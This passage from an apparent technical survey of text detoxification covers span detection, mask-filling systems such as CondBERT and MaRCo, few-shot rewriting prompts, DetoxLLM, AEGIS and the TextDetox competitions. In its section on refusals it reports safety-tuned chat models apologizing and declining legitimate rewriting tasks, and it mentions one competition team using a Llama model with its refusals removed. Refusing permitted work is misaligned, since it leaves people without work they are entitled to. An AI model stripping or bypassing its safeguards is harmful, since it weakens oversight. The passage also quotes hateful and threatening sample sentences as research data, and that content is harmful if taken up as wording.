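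He and colleagues used the same technique for spans, but had the model delete only the toxic words. A program then compared the two versions and treated the missing text as the span. Having the model name the toxic words instead would be ambiguous when a word is repeated. In one SemEval comment, the raters marked "dummy" twice in a row, and the answer "dummy" would not show which occurrence it referred to. The largest T5 model in the test reached an F1 of 0.643. SpanBERT, a BERT variant trained to fill longer blanks, reached 0.640 but took four times as long to train. He and colleagues retrained SpanBERT and the other rival systems themselves, so these figures are comparable with one another but not with the competition's.

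They also examined 100 of the model's errors by hand. In 17 the model had repeated the sentence unchanged, and in 12 the comparison program had drawn the span's boundaries wrongly. But in 47 the raters' labels were wrong. In one comment, for example, the raters had marked "stupid" but not "idiots", and the model had found both. If that sample is typical, nearly half of the measured errors in span detection are labelling mistakes by the raters. The method was less consistent when the researchers disguised toxic words by repeating letters or adding spaces. The model found the same span in only 57 of 100 altered comments, and missed all or part of it in 38.

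Newer models are better at finding toxic spans, but as of mid-2025 a small trained tagger was still ahead. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), SpanBERT found spans more accurately than every language model tested. GPT-4o came close, and the others did much worse. Asking the models to reason step by step helped Llama 70B and Claude Sonnet but not Llama 8B or GPT-4o. Reasoning usually raised recall but lowered precision, because the models marked more words. For mask-filling, the loss in precision outweighs the gain in recall, because the system may replace harmless words that the model marked.

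Models did much better at finding toxic texts than at finding the words responsible. In the ToxiGen test described earlier, *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* found that Llama 2 7B Chat, the tuned counterpart of one of Tang and colleagues' models, missed fewer than 1% of toxic texts. The two tests used different material, but we can't assume that a good whole-text critic is also a good span detector. The models tested for spans in 2025 are now old, so a developer should try a current one on a few hundred marked examples before training a tagger.

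### From blank to replacement

Once a system has found a toxic span, mask-filling takes five steps:

1. The system replaces the span with a mask, a special token that stands for a blank.
2. A model such as BERT proposes fillers, giving each word a probability based on the text on both sides of the blank.
3. The system penalises toxic fillers.
4. It ranks the fillers by how well they fit the sentence and how close they are in meaning to the word they replace.
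5. It inserts the best one and sends the whole sentence back to the critic. If the sentence fails, the system tries the next filler or masks another word.

Masking turns the fragment from Tang and colleagues' prompt into "It should be noted, since [blank] always misunderstand this point, that freedom". The table shows five possible fillers with invented figures. Fit is the model's probability for the word, similarity measures how close it is to the masked word, "idiots", and the final score is fit × similarity × (1 − toxicity).

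| Filler | Fit | Similarity | Toxicity | Score without penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiots | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.300 | 0.015 |
| people | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.125 | 0.123 |
| fools | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.102 | 0.031 |
| they | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| critics | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Without the penalty, the system would put "idiots" back, because it fits the sentence and matches the original meaning exactly. The penalty makes "people" the clear choice instead. Similarity in meaning also matters, because "they" fits the sentence almost as well as "people" but leaves unclear who is meant.

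The system then inserts "people" and the critic scores the sentence again. The new sentence would almost certainly pass, and Tang and colleagues use the same replacement in a prompt that teaches models to rewrite. But the replacement changes the meaning, because the writer complained about idiots misunderstanding the point and the new sentence is about people in general. "Some people" would be more faithful, but a system that puts exactly one word in each blank can't produce it.

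### CondBERT

*Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (Dale, Voronov and colleagues, 2021) introduced CondBERT, which follows this procedure closely and allows several words to fill one blank. CondBERT finds toxic words with a simple classifier that has learned one weight for each word from toxic and harmless texts, and it masks the words with high weights. The cut-off varies with the sentence, so a mildly rude sentence can still have its rudest word masked. BERT then proposes fillers, and CondBERT lowers the scores of toxic ones and reranks the others by similarity to the original word.

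A later test suggests that CondBERT often breaks the sentences it edits. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) ran CondBERT on hate speech and scored it 0.95 for removing harmful language, 0.62 for preserving content and 0.05 for fluency. ParaGeDi, a second system from the 2021 paper, paraphrases the whole sentence. It also scored 0.95 for removing harmful language, but scored 0.72 for preserving content and 0.62 for fluency. Hate speech is a hard case for word replacement because the hostility is often spread across the sentence, so CondBERT probably does better on ordinary insults.

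CondBERT also uses the same weight for a word wherever it occurs. No single weight is right for "cotton", which is harmless in a sentence about shirts but can be a racist taunt in a remark to a Black colleague.

### MaRCo

Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*, addressed this problem by comparing two language models. They started from BART, a model trained to reconstruct damaged text, and trained one copy further on a million clean comments and another on 100,000 toxic ones. Like Wang and colleagues' program, MaRCo masks each word in turn. It then compares the two copies' predictions for the blank, rather than using a classifier's score. Where the predictions differ greatly, the original word may be toxic in that context.

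The measure of disagreement for a word is

d = ½ KL(P⁺‖P⁻) + ½ KL(P⁻‖P⁺)

where P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that the clean and toxic models give to every possible word. KL(A‖B), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of A(x) × log(A(x)/B(x)) over all words x. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. (The paper calls d the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but that would compare each set with the average of the two.)

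Suppose only two words could fill a blank. If the clean model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the toxic model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, d is about 1.25. If the clean model gives them 0.6 and 0.4 and the toxic model gives them 0.5 each, d is about 0.02. MaRCo divides each d by the average d and masks the words whose result exceeds 1.2. With an average of 0.3, the results are about 4.2 and 0.07, so MaRCo masks the original word in the first case and keeps it in the second.

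A cut-off relative to the average will often catch harmless words, and the replacement step is designed to put them back. An unmodified BART reads the original sentence and tends to copy it, while the clean and toxic models read the masked version. For each next token, MaRCo adds up the three models' raw scores, which are called logits:

z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻

Here z comes from the unmodified model, z⁺ from the clean one and z⁻ from the toxic one. On one dataset, Hallinan and colleagues set α₁ to 1.5 and α₂ to 4.25, so a high score from the toxic model counts heavily against a word. In an invented example, the unmodified model gives "idiots" 6 and "people" 3, the clean model gives them 1 and 4, and the toxic model gives them 4 and 3. "Idiots" then totals 6 + 1.5 − 17 = −9.5 and "people" totals 3 + 6 − 12.75 = −3.75, so MaRCo writes "people". If the clean and toxic models had differed less, MaRCo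 would have kept the original word, which the unmodified model scored higher. Masking a word by mistake is therefore less harmful than in CondBERT. BART can also fill one blank with several words or none.

Hallinan and colleagues tested MaRCo on three sets of texts that contain little open abuse. The first came from a blog where people post microaggressions (slights that reveal a prejudice), and the second from a Reddit forum on the same subject. The third, DynaHate, contains hate speech that people wrote to fool a classifier. The table gives average Perspective scores and perplexity; lower is better for both.

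| Test set | Toxicity: original | CondBERT | MaRCo | Perplexity: original | CondBERT | MaRCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microaggression blog | 0.272 | 0.148 | 0.141 | 70 | 89 | 39 |
| Reddit forum | 0.344 | 0.190 | 0.186 | 89 | 131 | 49 |
| DynaHate | 0.578 | 0.293 | 0.277 | 220 | 200 | 129 |

MaRCo's lead over CondBERT is tiny by Perspective's scores but larger by human judgment. Judges comparing the two systems' rewrites of the same text picked MaRCo's as less toxic 2.2 times as often as CondBERT's, and the advantage was greatest on the two microaggression sets. The human result deserves more weight here because Perspective is unreliable on microaggressions. Posts from the blog had an average Perspective score of 0.272 before rewriting, so a correction loop that used Perspective as its critic with a threshold of 0.5 would have left most of them unchanged without ever running MaRCo.

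MaRCo's fluency figures are less impressive than they look. Its rewrites have lower perplexity than the human originals, but that may only mean they are blander. The judges flagged 9.3% of them as ungrammatical or awkward, nearly the same as CondBERT's 9.7%. CondBERT scored slightly higher for similarity to the original, about 0.96 against 0.95. But a system can get a perfect similarity score by changing nothing, and CondBERT left the toxic sentence unchanged in one of the three examples that the paper prints side by side. In another, it reworded the opening but kept the slur.

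MaRCo takes more computing time to set up, since training the two extra copies of BART took 42 hours of GPU time. After that, both systems rewrote 100 sentences in about 30 seconds.

### Fillers that are toxic too

After a toxic word is masked, the most likely filler is often another insult. Few polite nouns fit one of Wang and colleagues' masked sentences, "You're a complete [blank] if that's what you think". Penalising toxic fillers helps only if the system recognises them as toxic. In Hallinan and colleagues' test, CondBERT missed a slur against disabled people and left it in place. A system that uses the same word weights to choose masks and to penalise fillers could also insert that slur into another sentence. A different critic should therefore do the final check, and it should score the whole sentence rather than the new word.

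### Blanks that erase the point

Sometimes an insult is the main content of a sentence, so replacing it changes the meaning. Wang and colleagues' program turned "but hillary's a liar" into "but hillary's a [blank]". Filling the blank with a word such as "politician" makes the sentence polite but removes the accusation. Keeping the accusation would require rewording the sentence, as in "But Hillary doesn't tell the truth", because no single polite noun expresses it.

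Fillers can also change a claim that the system should have kept. One writer complained of hating a neighbourhood because so many Black people were around. CondBERT changed the complaint about living there into "i could be living here" and the residents into "nice people", which reverses the writer's view. MaRCo deleted only the word "black". The result is no longer racist on its face, but it is now a complaint about crowding, which the writer never mentioned. In the slur example, MaRCo produced a clean and fluent but absurd sentence about refusing to eat food touched "by a human being".

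Idioms are hard to edit in parts because their words depend on one another. One of the four examples in Tang and colleagues' rewriting prompt changes "Thus when s*** hits the fan insects will prove to be a" to "Thus the fan insects will prove to be". The edit removes the swear word but leaves "the fan", which now seems to describe the insects. A human editor would have replaced the whole idiom with something like "when things go wrong". To allow that, a span detector would have to mark the entire idiom, including its harmless words.

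### Claims with no word to mask

Hallinan and colleagues give the example "because ain't nobody got time to pick all that cotton", a taunt about slavery that contains no insulting words. MaRCo removed the reference by changing "cotton" to "up", whereas CondBERT left the sentence unchanged. MaRCo's edit worked because the allusion depended on one word, which is not true of the post quoted earlier, "Where is white history month?"

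Threats show the limit more clearly. The rewriting model from He and colleagues, which wasn't restricted to filling blanks, changed "someone should give this idiot a slap on the head" to "someone should give him a slap on the head". This removed the insult, but the toxicity score fell only from 0.939 to 0.721 because the rewrite still contained a recommendation to hit someone. The human reference rewrite, "someone should give him a lesson", scored 0.257, but it had to change the proposed action.

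A span detector that always marks some words makes these cases worse. Pavlopoulos and colleagues noticed that many systems marked words even in comments where the raters had marked none. If a mask-filler relies on such a detector, it replaces harmless words and leaves the offensive claim in place. It is safer to let the detector mark nothing and to send the sentence to a model that can rewrite all of it.

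Even that may not produce an acceptable text. Another sentence in He and colleagues' data, "if you hold a knife against the cops you deserve to be shot!", scored 0.827, and the human reference rewrite leaves it unchanged. The sentence contains no insult to remove, and any version mild enough to pass would make a different claim. A loop has to let such a sentence through, change its claim or withhold it.

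## Rewriting a whole sentence from examples in the prompt

A model that rewrites the whole sentence can reorder words, change the grammar and replace an idiom at once. In-context learning makes this possible without a training run. However, this method gives less control, and the model may alter parts of the sentence that were fine. Some models also refuse to handle toxic text.

### When a paraphrase works better

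Deleting or replacing a rude word is enough when the word only adds emphasis. For example, "Close the damn window" can become "Close the window" without changing the request. When the rude word is essential to the claim, the rest of the sentence often has to change too. *ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022) compares several systems on "economies of venezuela, iraq, etc still s***". Deleting the swear word left the sentence unfinished. CondBERT, which has to fill the blank, produced "still exist today". A BART model trained on whole-sentence paraphrases produced "are still bad", which preserves the writer's meaning.

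Six language researchers then judged the systems' rewrites of 200 sentences. The table gives the percentage that passed each test.

| System | Non-toxic | Same meaning | Fluent | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting swear words | 78.5 | 44.5 | 36.5 | 21 |
| CondBERT | 93.5 | 25 | 61.5 | 15 |
| ParaGeDi | 93 | 41.5 | 87 | 37 |
| BART trained on paraphrase pairs | 83 | 92.5 | 96 | 76 |

CondBERT cleaned more sentences than BART but kept the meaning of only a quarter of them. Like BART, ParaGeDi rewrites whole sentences, but it was not trained on toxic sentences paired with clean versions, and its output passed all three tests half as often as BART's. Good training pairs therefore seem to matter as much as the freedom to rephrase. However, BART had an advantage because its training pairs came from the same collection as the test sentences.

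A paraphrase can also change a proposed action, which helps with some threats. One tweet in ParaDeHate, the dataset of rewritten hate speech introduced in *LLM in the Loop*, asks somebody to choke a heckler at a golf tournament. The rewrite, which begins "Somebody please stop the person who keeps yelling", keeps the wish for quiet but removes the violence.

### Where the example pairs come from

Logacheva and colleagues built ParaDetox, the main English collection of such pairs, through three crowdsourced tasks. They took 7,000 toxic sentences from each of three sources, Reddit, Twitter and Jigsaw's comment data, and gave every sentence to three workers, who rewrote it or chose "I can't rewrite the text". Other workers then checked whether the two versions meant the same, and in the third task workers checked whether the rewrite was still offensive. Workers were paid for a rewrite only if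 it passed both checks, and for a "can't rewrite" answer only if somebody else agreed.

The result was 20,437 paraphrases of 12,610 sentences, for about $812. Roughly 40% of the input sentences produced no usable pair. Some of those have offensive content as well as offensive wording, such as "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" The Jigsaw comments were the hardest to rewrite, with usable results for only 44%. Their toxicity also depended least on swearing, with common swear words accounting for about 3% of the edits, compared with 28% for Reddit and 22% for Twitter.

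A model prompted with these pairs will tend to imitate the workers' habits. On average, the workers made 1.36 changes per sentence and shortened it from 12.1 tokens to 10.4. They often fixed spelling and punctuation too, and some replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms. A crime-fiction tool that used those pairs could learn to over-correct, so it's worth reading every example before putting it in a prompt.

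*MultiParaDetox* (2024) extends the method to Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) adds at least 1,000 pairs each in German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese, but covers only vulgar or profane language, not deep insults or group hatred. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) uses language models to write the pairs.

Machine-written pairs are cheap but keep less of the original content. *LLM in the Loop* repeated the ParaDetox procedure with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in place of the workers, and trained one BART model on each version. The model trained on machine-written pairs scored higher for fluency (0.91 against 0.71) but lower for keeping the content (0.70 against 0.85). For a prompt that needs only ten examples, human-written ones are affordable and probably better.

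### What to tell the model to keep

An instruction to "make this polite" leaves the model to decide how much of the sentence may change. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes rules for human rewriters that work equally well as instructions for a model. Rewriters had to rephrase wherever they could and delete only as a last resort. The team that corrected machine-written Hebrew rewrites looked for excessive softening, missing content, new information, imprecise synonyms and leftover toxicity. Their prompt also contained examples of unwanted behaviour, such as giving the writer advice.

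*LLM in the Loop* adds some practical rules: keep user mentions and numbers exactly as they are, and return the new text without comments. A prompt that combines these ideas might begin like this:

> Rewrite the sentence without insults, slurs, swearing or threats. Keep its claim, the people it is about, any negation, and all names and numbers. Keep the criticism as strong as it was. Do not add advice or comments. If the sentence is already acceptable, return it unchanged. If no acceptable version would make the same point, return only "CANNOT REWRITE".

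The example pairs in the prompt should include a harmless sentence returned unchanged and one answered with "CANNOT REWRITE". Otherwise every example shows an edit, and the model may edit every sentence it is given.

A stricter prompt can make a model replace single words instead of paraphrasing the whole sentence. In *HF_Detox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, Farid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o mini to find each toxic word, choose a neutral synonym, swap it in and check that nothing else had changed. This suits swearing and simple insults but can't fix a threat made of ordinary words.

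### How many examples, and which ones

Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj (2024), in *GPT-DETOX*, measured the effect of examples with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now old. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, while a few-shot prompt adds worked examples. They tried 1, 3, 5, 8 and 10 examples and chose them in three ways:

- At random from the training pairs.
- By shared words: the program finds the toxic words in the input and picks pairs whose toxic sentence contains one of them.
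- By similarity: an embedding model turns every sentence into a list of numbers, and the program picks the pairs closest to the input. Closeness is the cosine similarity, (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

Word matching fails when the hostility is implicit, because there is no toxic word to match. Similarity search still works if the collection contains comparable sentences.

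The scores below are for ParaDetox's 671 test sentences. The joint score, J, multiplies the other three: the share of outputs that a classifier calls non-toxic, their similarity to the original, and the share that are grammatical. (The rows don't multiply exactly, probably because the calculation runs sentence by sentence.)

| Rewriter | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
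| Human reference | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Zero-shot | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 5 random examples | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 10 examples with shared words | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 10 similar examples | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Best output from all prompts | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Most of the gain comes from including any examples. Five random pairs raised J by 0.05, and careful selection added only 0.02. On APPDIA, a set of about 2,000 offensive Reddit comments rewritten by sociolinguists, J was 0.61 without examples, 0.69 with random ones and 0.70 with matched ones. A developer can therefore start with five to ten fixed pairs and add retrieval later if tests show it is worthwhile. Pesaranghader and colleagues report only the best number of examples for each method, which slightly inflates the few-shot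 scores.

Adding examples to the prompt improved similarity but made toxicity slightly worse. GPT-3.5 rewrote sentences freely and at length without examples, but when given them it made small edits like those in the pairs, and more toxic wording survived. Which prompt is better depends on whether lost meaning or remaining toxicity is the worse error. The human rewrites had a lower J than every prompted version, so a high J does not show that a model rewrites better than people do.

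The last row combines 16 prompts: one without examples, plus three selection methods at five sizes. The program ran them all and kept the output with the highest J for each sentence. Since J was used both to choose the outputs and to evaluate them, it could only go up. A rewrite with a high J can still be threatening. In one of the paper's examples, the input warned another user not to change the writer's edits, "or i will come to your house, and i will cut you". The highest-scoring rewrite, at 0.95, replaced "cut" with "confront" but kept the threat to come to the user's house. "There will be consequences", which is vaguer but less menacing, scored 0.69.

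Three annotators compared the ordinary few-shot prompt, with ten similar examples, to the trained BART model. They preferred the prompted rewrite 76% of the time for non-toxicity, 81% for meaning and 84% for fluency. Nobody evaluated the combined version this way. Running many prompts is reasonable, but a different critic should choose the best rewrite.

### DetoxLLM, a trained alternative

In *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) trained a dedicated rewriter called DetoxLLM. They prompted ChatGPT to write clean versions of toxic texts and toxic versions of clean ones, and discarded a pair if any of six classifiers flagged the clean version as toxic or if none flagged the toxic version. They then trained Llama 2 7B to explain why a text is toxic before rewriting it. The training texts came from Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter, and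 the main test used other sources, including Facebook, YouTube and Fox News comments.

| Model | Non-toxic | Similarity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on ParaDetox | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 7B trained on ParaDetox | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| DetoxLLM | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

DetoxLLM removed far more toxicity than the same Llama model trained on ParaDetox, but it also changed far more of the text and had a lower joint score. Khondaker and colleagues still name DetoxLLM as the best because they consider removing toxicity more important than avoiding a few alterations. That priority may suit a chatbot's own output, but it suits an editing tool for human writers less well.

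Human raters gave one of the top two grades to 67.5% of DetoxLLM's rewrites and to 40.6% of the rewrites from BART trained on ParaDetox. BART trained on the new pairs reached 65.6%, so most of the improvement came from the new training data rather than from the larger model or the explanations.

Khondaker and colleagues also wrote 15 texts containing swear words with disguised spelling and inspected the models' rewrites themselves. BART trained on ParaDetox produced two rewrites that were both clean and faithful, BART trained on the new pairs produced eight, and DetoxLLM produced 12. Fifteen hand-picked texts are few, but a gap between two and 12 is unlikely to be chance. In a larger automatic test on 5,000 sentences, a classifier rated 93% of the ParaDetox model's outputs clean and 97% of DetoxLLM's. That gap is much smaller, partly because this test didn't check whether the rewrites kept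 the original meaning and the classifier may have missed disguised words.

### When the model refuses

A safety-trained model asked to rewrite an insult may respond to the insult instead of doing the task. In Khondaker and colleagues' comparison, 98% of the outputs from the chat version of Llama 2 were rated non-toxic, but their similarity score was only 0.20. The model often apologized instead of rewriting the text. An apology passes any toxicity critic, so a loop that checks only toxicity will accept it.

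*LLM in the Loop* chose GPT-4o mini for ParaDeHate because it refused less often than GPT-4o. The evidence for that choice was weak because the test used only 20 texts. GPT-4o mini complied with 80% of requests and GPT-4o with 70%, a difference of two texts. In the full run, GPT-4o mini at first failed to rewrite 4,103 of the 11,905 hate-speech posts. A longer prompt explaining that the purpose was respectful communication recovered 474 of them. The researchers dropped the other 3,629, or 30% of all the posts, and kept 8,276 pairs of original and rewritten posts.

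Dropping sentences that the model doesn't rewrite is acceptable when building a dataset, though it makes the dataset easier than real traffic. A live system has to handle every text and distinguish a model's refusal from a sentence that nobody could rewrite. A native speaker preparing Japanese pairs for the 2025 competition that Dementieva and colleagues describe got only 600 pairs from 3,488 candidate sentences, mostly because the rejected sentences were toxic throughout.

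A sensible procedure would be:

1. Detect the refusal. The program can look for the agreed "CANNOT REWRITE" answer, and treat an output that shares almost nothing with the original as a probable refusal.
2. Retry once with a prompt that explains the purpose. The 474 recovered posts suggest that this helps occasionally, so further retries with the same model are a poor use of money.
3. Try a second model, preferably one trained for rewriting.
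4. If that fails too, withhold the text. When a model wrote it, the system can discard it and generate a different continuation. When a person wrote it, the system should ask that person to rephrase or send the text to a moderator.

The system should never return the original sentence or present the model's apology as the writer's words. Alternatively, DetoxLLM rewrites the text anyway and uses a second model to warn the user if the meaning has probably changed. This is useful when the writer can reject the result.

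### AEGIS: telling the model which words are toxic

Span detection and paraphrasing can be combined. A detector marks the toxic words, and the rewriter receives them as hints but can also change the rest of the sentence. *AEGIS* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this combination in English, Mandarin Chinese and Korean.

Their detector is a small multilingual model, trained separately for each language on posts with marked spans. It classifies the whole text, labels each token as harmless or as part of a milder or stronger toxic span, and predicts which group the text targets. A program discards spans with a confidence below 0.6 and spans of only one token. Discarding single-token spans is risky, because most spans in the SemEval competition were single words, and a common insult may be a single token.

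The rewriting model receives the sentence with each span's position, strength and target. Park and colleagues used versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 with about 1 to 4 billion parameters and left their weights unchanged. They chose small models because a stronger one might rewrite well without these hints, which would hide the hints' effect. The detector checks the first rewrite for toxicity and similarity to the original. If either result misses its threshold, the rewriting model assesses whether any toxicity remains and whether the meaning is preserved, gives feedback and tries again, for up to three rounds.

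The main comparison appears to use English and the smallest Llama model, whose scores elsewhere in the paper are almost identical. BERTScore measures similarity in meaning by comparing the words of two texts in context. The last two columns are ratings from 1 to 5 by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Method | Toxicity score | BERTScore | Meaning kept | Toxicity removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.87 | 4.37 |
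| Span hints | 0.35 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Span hints and reflection | 0.25 | 0.88 | 3.19 | 4.66 |

The hints greatly improved the toxicity score, but that score comes partly from the same detector that supplied the hints, so a rewrite that follows them is almost bound to score well. Gemini rated the rewrites without hints as slightly better at removing toxicity and much worse at keeping the meaning. The safer conclusion is that hints helped the small model stay close to the original. Reflection removed more toxicity by both measures, but the paper doesn't compare it with the same number of attempts without feedback.

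Hints did not make small models better than trained ones. In English, the best Llama version scored 3.03 for meaning and 4.43 for toxicity removal, while DetoxLLM scored 3.60 and 4.90. The BART model trained on ParaDetox scored a perfect 5.00 for meaning but 1.53 for toxicity removal, which suggests that it left many of these hateful posts nearly unchanged. Results also varied with the model and the language. In Korean, the smallest Llama model scored only 2.45 for meaning and 2.09 for toxicity removal. Extra rounds tended to lower toxicity but preserve less of the meaning. In one Chinese example, AEGIS changed a claim that disabled people are a burden to society into the statement that they are part of it, which reverses the writer's view.

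Park and colleagues call their work exploratory. They compared AEGIS with few other systems, relied on automatic scores and a model's ratings instead of a large human evaluation, and did not show that hints help stronger models. The detector needs training data with marked spans, which many languages lack, and the extra stages make each rewrite slower and more expensive. A developer with a capable current model should test a plain few-shot prompt first and add hints only if they improve human ratings.

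### The TextDetox competitions

Competitions organised by PAN, a series of text-analysis challenges, allow a broader comparison of prompting with training. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024) covered nine languages, and *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* (2025) covered 15. Both rated non-toxicity, similarity and fluency, but scores from the two years are not comparable because the 2025 joint score also takes human rewrites into account in all three parts.

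A prompted model won the human evaluation in the 2024 competition. According to Farid and colleagues, the winning team gave ten examples per language to a version of Llama 3 70B with its refusals removed, except for Amharic, where it used a trained model, mT0-XL. The team's average joint score was 0.774. The runner-up, which scored 0.741, trained mT0-XL on the competition's pairs and on preferences between outputs. The runner-up's system came first on the automatic leaderboard with 0.523, where the winner of the human evaluation wasn't among the top three.

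Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, marked every input word that appeared in a toxic lexicon. A trained rewriter, a version of mT0-XL, then rewrote the text with special attention to the marked words. A classifier scored the result for toxicity, and any output above 0.5 went through the rewriter again.

The entry came ninth with an average joint score of 0.612. In English, 92% of its outputs were non-toxic, up from 90% in an earlier version without the classifier, but similarity fell from 0.68 to 0.60. The team had also trained the rewriter further between the two versions, so the classifier may not be responsible for either change. Some second rewrites were non-toxic but useless, such as "Please be kind" regardless of the input. In Chinese, only 28% of outputs were non-toxic. Part of the difficulty is that the lexicon has 140,517 entries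 for Russian but only 133 for Hindi, so the rewriter gets much more help in some languages than in others.

Farid and colleagues did better with their single step-by-step instruction to GPT-4o mini, without training the model. In the competition's later evaluation, they came fourth on the nine languages that had training pairs, with an average of 0.768, and third on the six that had none, with 0.718. They had also wanted to train the model, but OpenAI's rules on harmful content blocked the toxic training pairs. Their prompt was weakest in Amharic, Tatar and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), where it scored between 0.51 and 0.59.

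## Cleaning the prompt before continuing it with Detox-Chain

The rewriting methods described so far start from a toxic sentence. When a model is about to continue somebody else's text, a system can first remove the abuse from the prompt, so that the model has nothing toxic to continue. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed a method of this kind, Detox-Chain, in *Detoxify Language Model Step-by-Step*. They revised the paper in 2024 and renamed it *CMD*, short for context-aware model self-detoxification.

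In Detox-Chain, the model writes out several steps before it writes the continuation. Tang and colleagues trained the model to do this after prompting alone failed.

### Staying on topic without staying toxic

A language model predicts text that is likely to follow its prompt, while methods such as DExperts lower the probability of toxic words. These aims conflict when the prompt is toxic, and changing the subject is an easy way to avoid toxic words. Tang and colleagues measured this drift with a similarity score between each toxic prompt and its continuation, where 1 means the same meaning. Most continuations from plain GPT2-XL and LLaMA scored between 0.4 and 0.8. With DExperts or GeDi, another method that steers word probabilities, the range fell to between 0.2 and 0.6. Given a hateful prompt in one of their examples, DExperts produced a nontoxic continuation by repeating the word "Memphis"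 until the text ended.

The exact similarity values deserve little weight because the paper's appendix links to a sentence model built for Swedish, although the texts are in English. But the direction of the difference is plausible, and DExperts also produced less fluent text according to the paper's perplexity scores.

Cleaning the prompt removes the conflict between staying on topic and staying polite. When Tang and colleagues replaced the toxic words in prompts with neutral placeholders, toxicity fell most in the continuations closest to the prompt's meaning, which had been the most toxic before the change.

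### Why prompting alone failed

To clean its own prompt, a model has to recognise the toxic words and then rewrite them. Models of the time had failed to find toxic segments when given examples in the prompt, and they were no better at rewriting. Tang and colleagues instructed GPT2-XL and LLaMA 7B to turn toxic prompts into clean ones. The average toxicity score fell from 0.68 to 0.18 for GPT2-XL and to 0.25 for LLaMA, but similarity to the original was only 0.40 and 0.47, respectively, because the models tended to continue the text instead of rewriting it.

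Current models may not need the training. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* found that small instruction-tuned models from 2024 recognise toxic statements well. Prompted models also now do well in rewriting competitions. A developer who wants to clean prompts should first try asking a current model to do it.

### Building the training data

The models couldn't produce the steps themselves, so Tang and colleagues used other tools to build examples of the steps and trained the models on those examples. They took prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and put each toxic one through four steps.

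1. A detector called Segment-CNN splits the prompt into two-word segments and gives each a toxicity score.
2. A program masks every segment that scores 0.3 or more.
3. GENIUS, a model trained to rebuild a text from a few surviving fragments, fills the blanks. Perspective checks the result, and GENIUS tries again up to five times if it is still toxic.
4. The model that will later be trained continues the clean prompt. Perspective checks the continuation too, and the model tries again up to five times if it is toxic. In both this step and the previous one, the program discards a text that is still toxic after the last attempt.

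Tang and colleagues trained a detector, Segment-CNN, because scoring every segment of about 80,000 prompts with Perspective would have been slow. BERT processes the whole sentence and represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on its context. A small convolutional network, which applies the same calculation to one short stretch after another, then scores the segments. The training data were Jigsaw's comments, with Perspective's scores as labels, and errors on toxic segments counted twice as much as errors on harmless ones. Tang and colleagues also inserted toxic segments into the comments at random to give the detector more toxic examples.

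A detector trained this way inherits Perspective's mistakes, and the low threshold makes their effect worse. If Perspective scores the name of a minority group at 0.35, the program masks the name, even though it would pass as harmless under the usual cut-off of 0.5.

The choice of two words is a compromise. Longer segments catch more of the toxicity but take more of the sentence with them.

| Segment length | Similarity to the original | Toxicity after masking |
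|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.831 | 0.202 |
| Two words | 0.812 | 0.170 |
| Three words | 0.734 | 0.145 |

Moving from one word to two removes a fair amount of toxicity with a small loss of meaning. Adding a third word lowers similarity about four times as much as adding the second did, and removes less toxicity.

In step 4, the model to be trained writes the continuation, so the target text is already in its own style. Training then has to teach the cleaning steps and a preference for mild continuations, but not a new writing style.

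Tang and colleagues also built a second set of training data, at a cost of about $100, by prompting OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to carry out each step. Models trained on that data continued toxic prompts with toxic text far more often than models trained on data from the four-step pipeline. The difference probably starts at the masking step. Models trained on either set judged whether a prompt was toxic with about 90% accuracy, but accuracy on individual segments was about 94% with the pipeline data and 77% to 80% with the OpenAI data. For the models trained on the OpenAI data, as in the span-detection tests, finding the toxic words was harder than recognising a toxic text.

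### The chain on one example

Each training example joins the steps into a single text with fixed phrases between them. For the prompt about a neighbour used earlier, a slightly simplified version would be:

Take the prompt "My neighbour is a bloody idiot who". After the cue "Let's detoxify step by step", Detox-Chain labels the text toxic and masks the toxic portion, leaving "My neighbour is a [blank] who". It then fills the blank with suitable clean words, giving "My neighbour is a thoughtless man who". The rephrased prompt is classed as having enough context, so the chain continues it as "My neighbour is a thoughtless man who parks across my drive."

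After training, the model needs only the first line and writes everything below it in one pass. It uses no detector, mask-filler or critic at run time. An application would show the user only the end of the last line. If the prompt is harmless, the model writes that it is and goes straight to the continuation.

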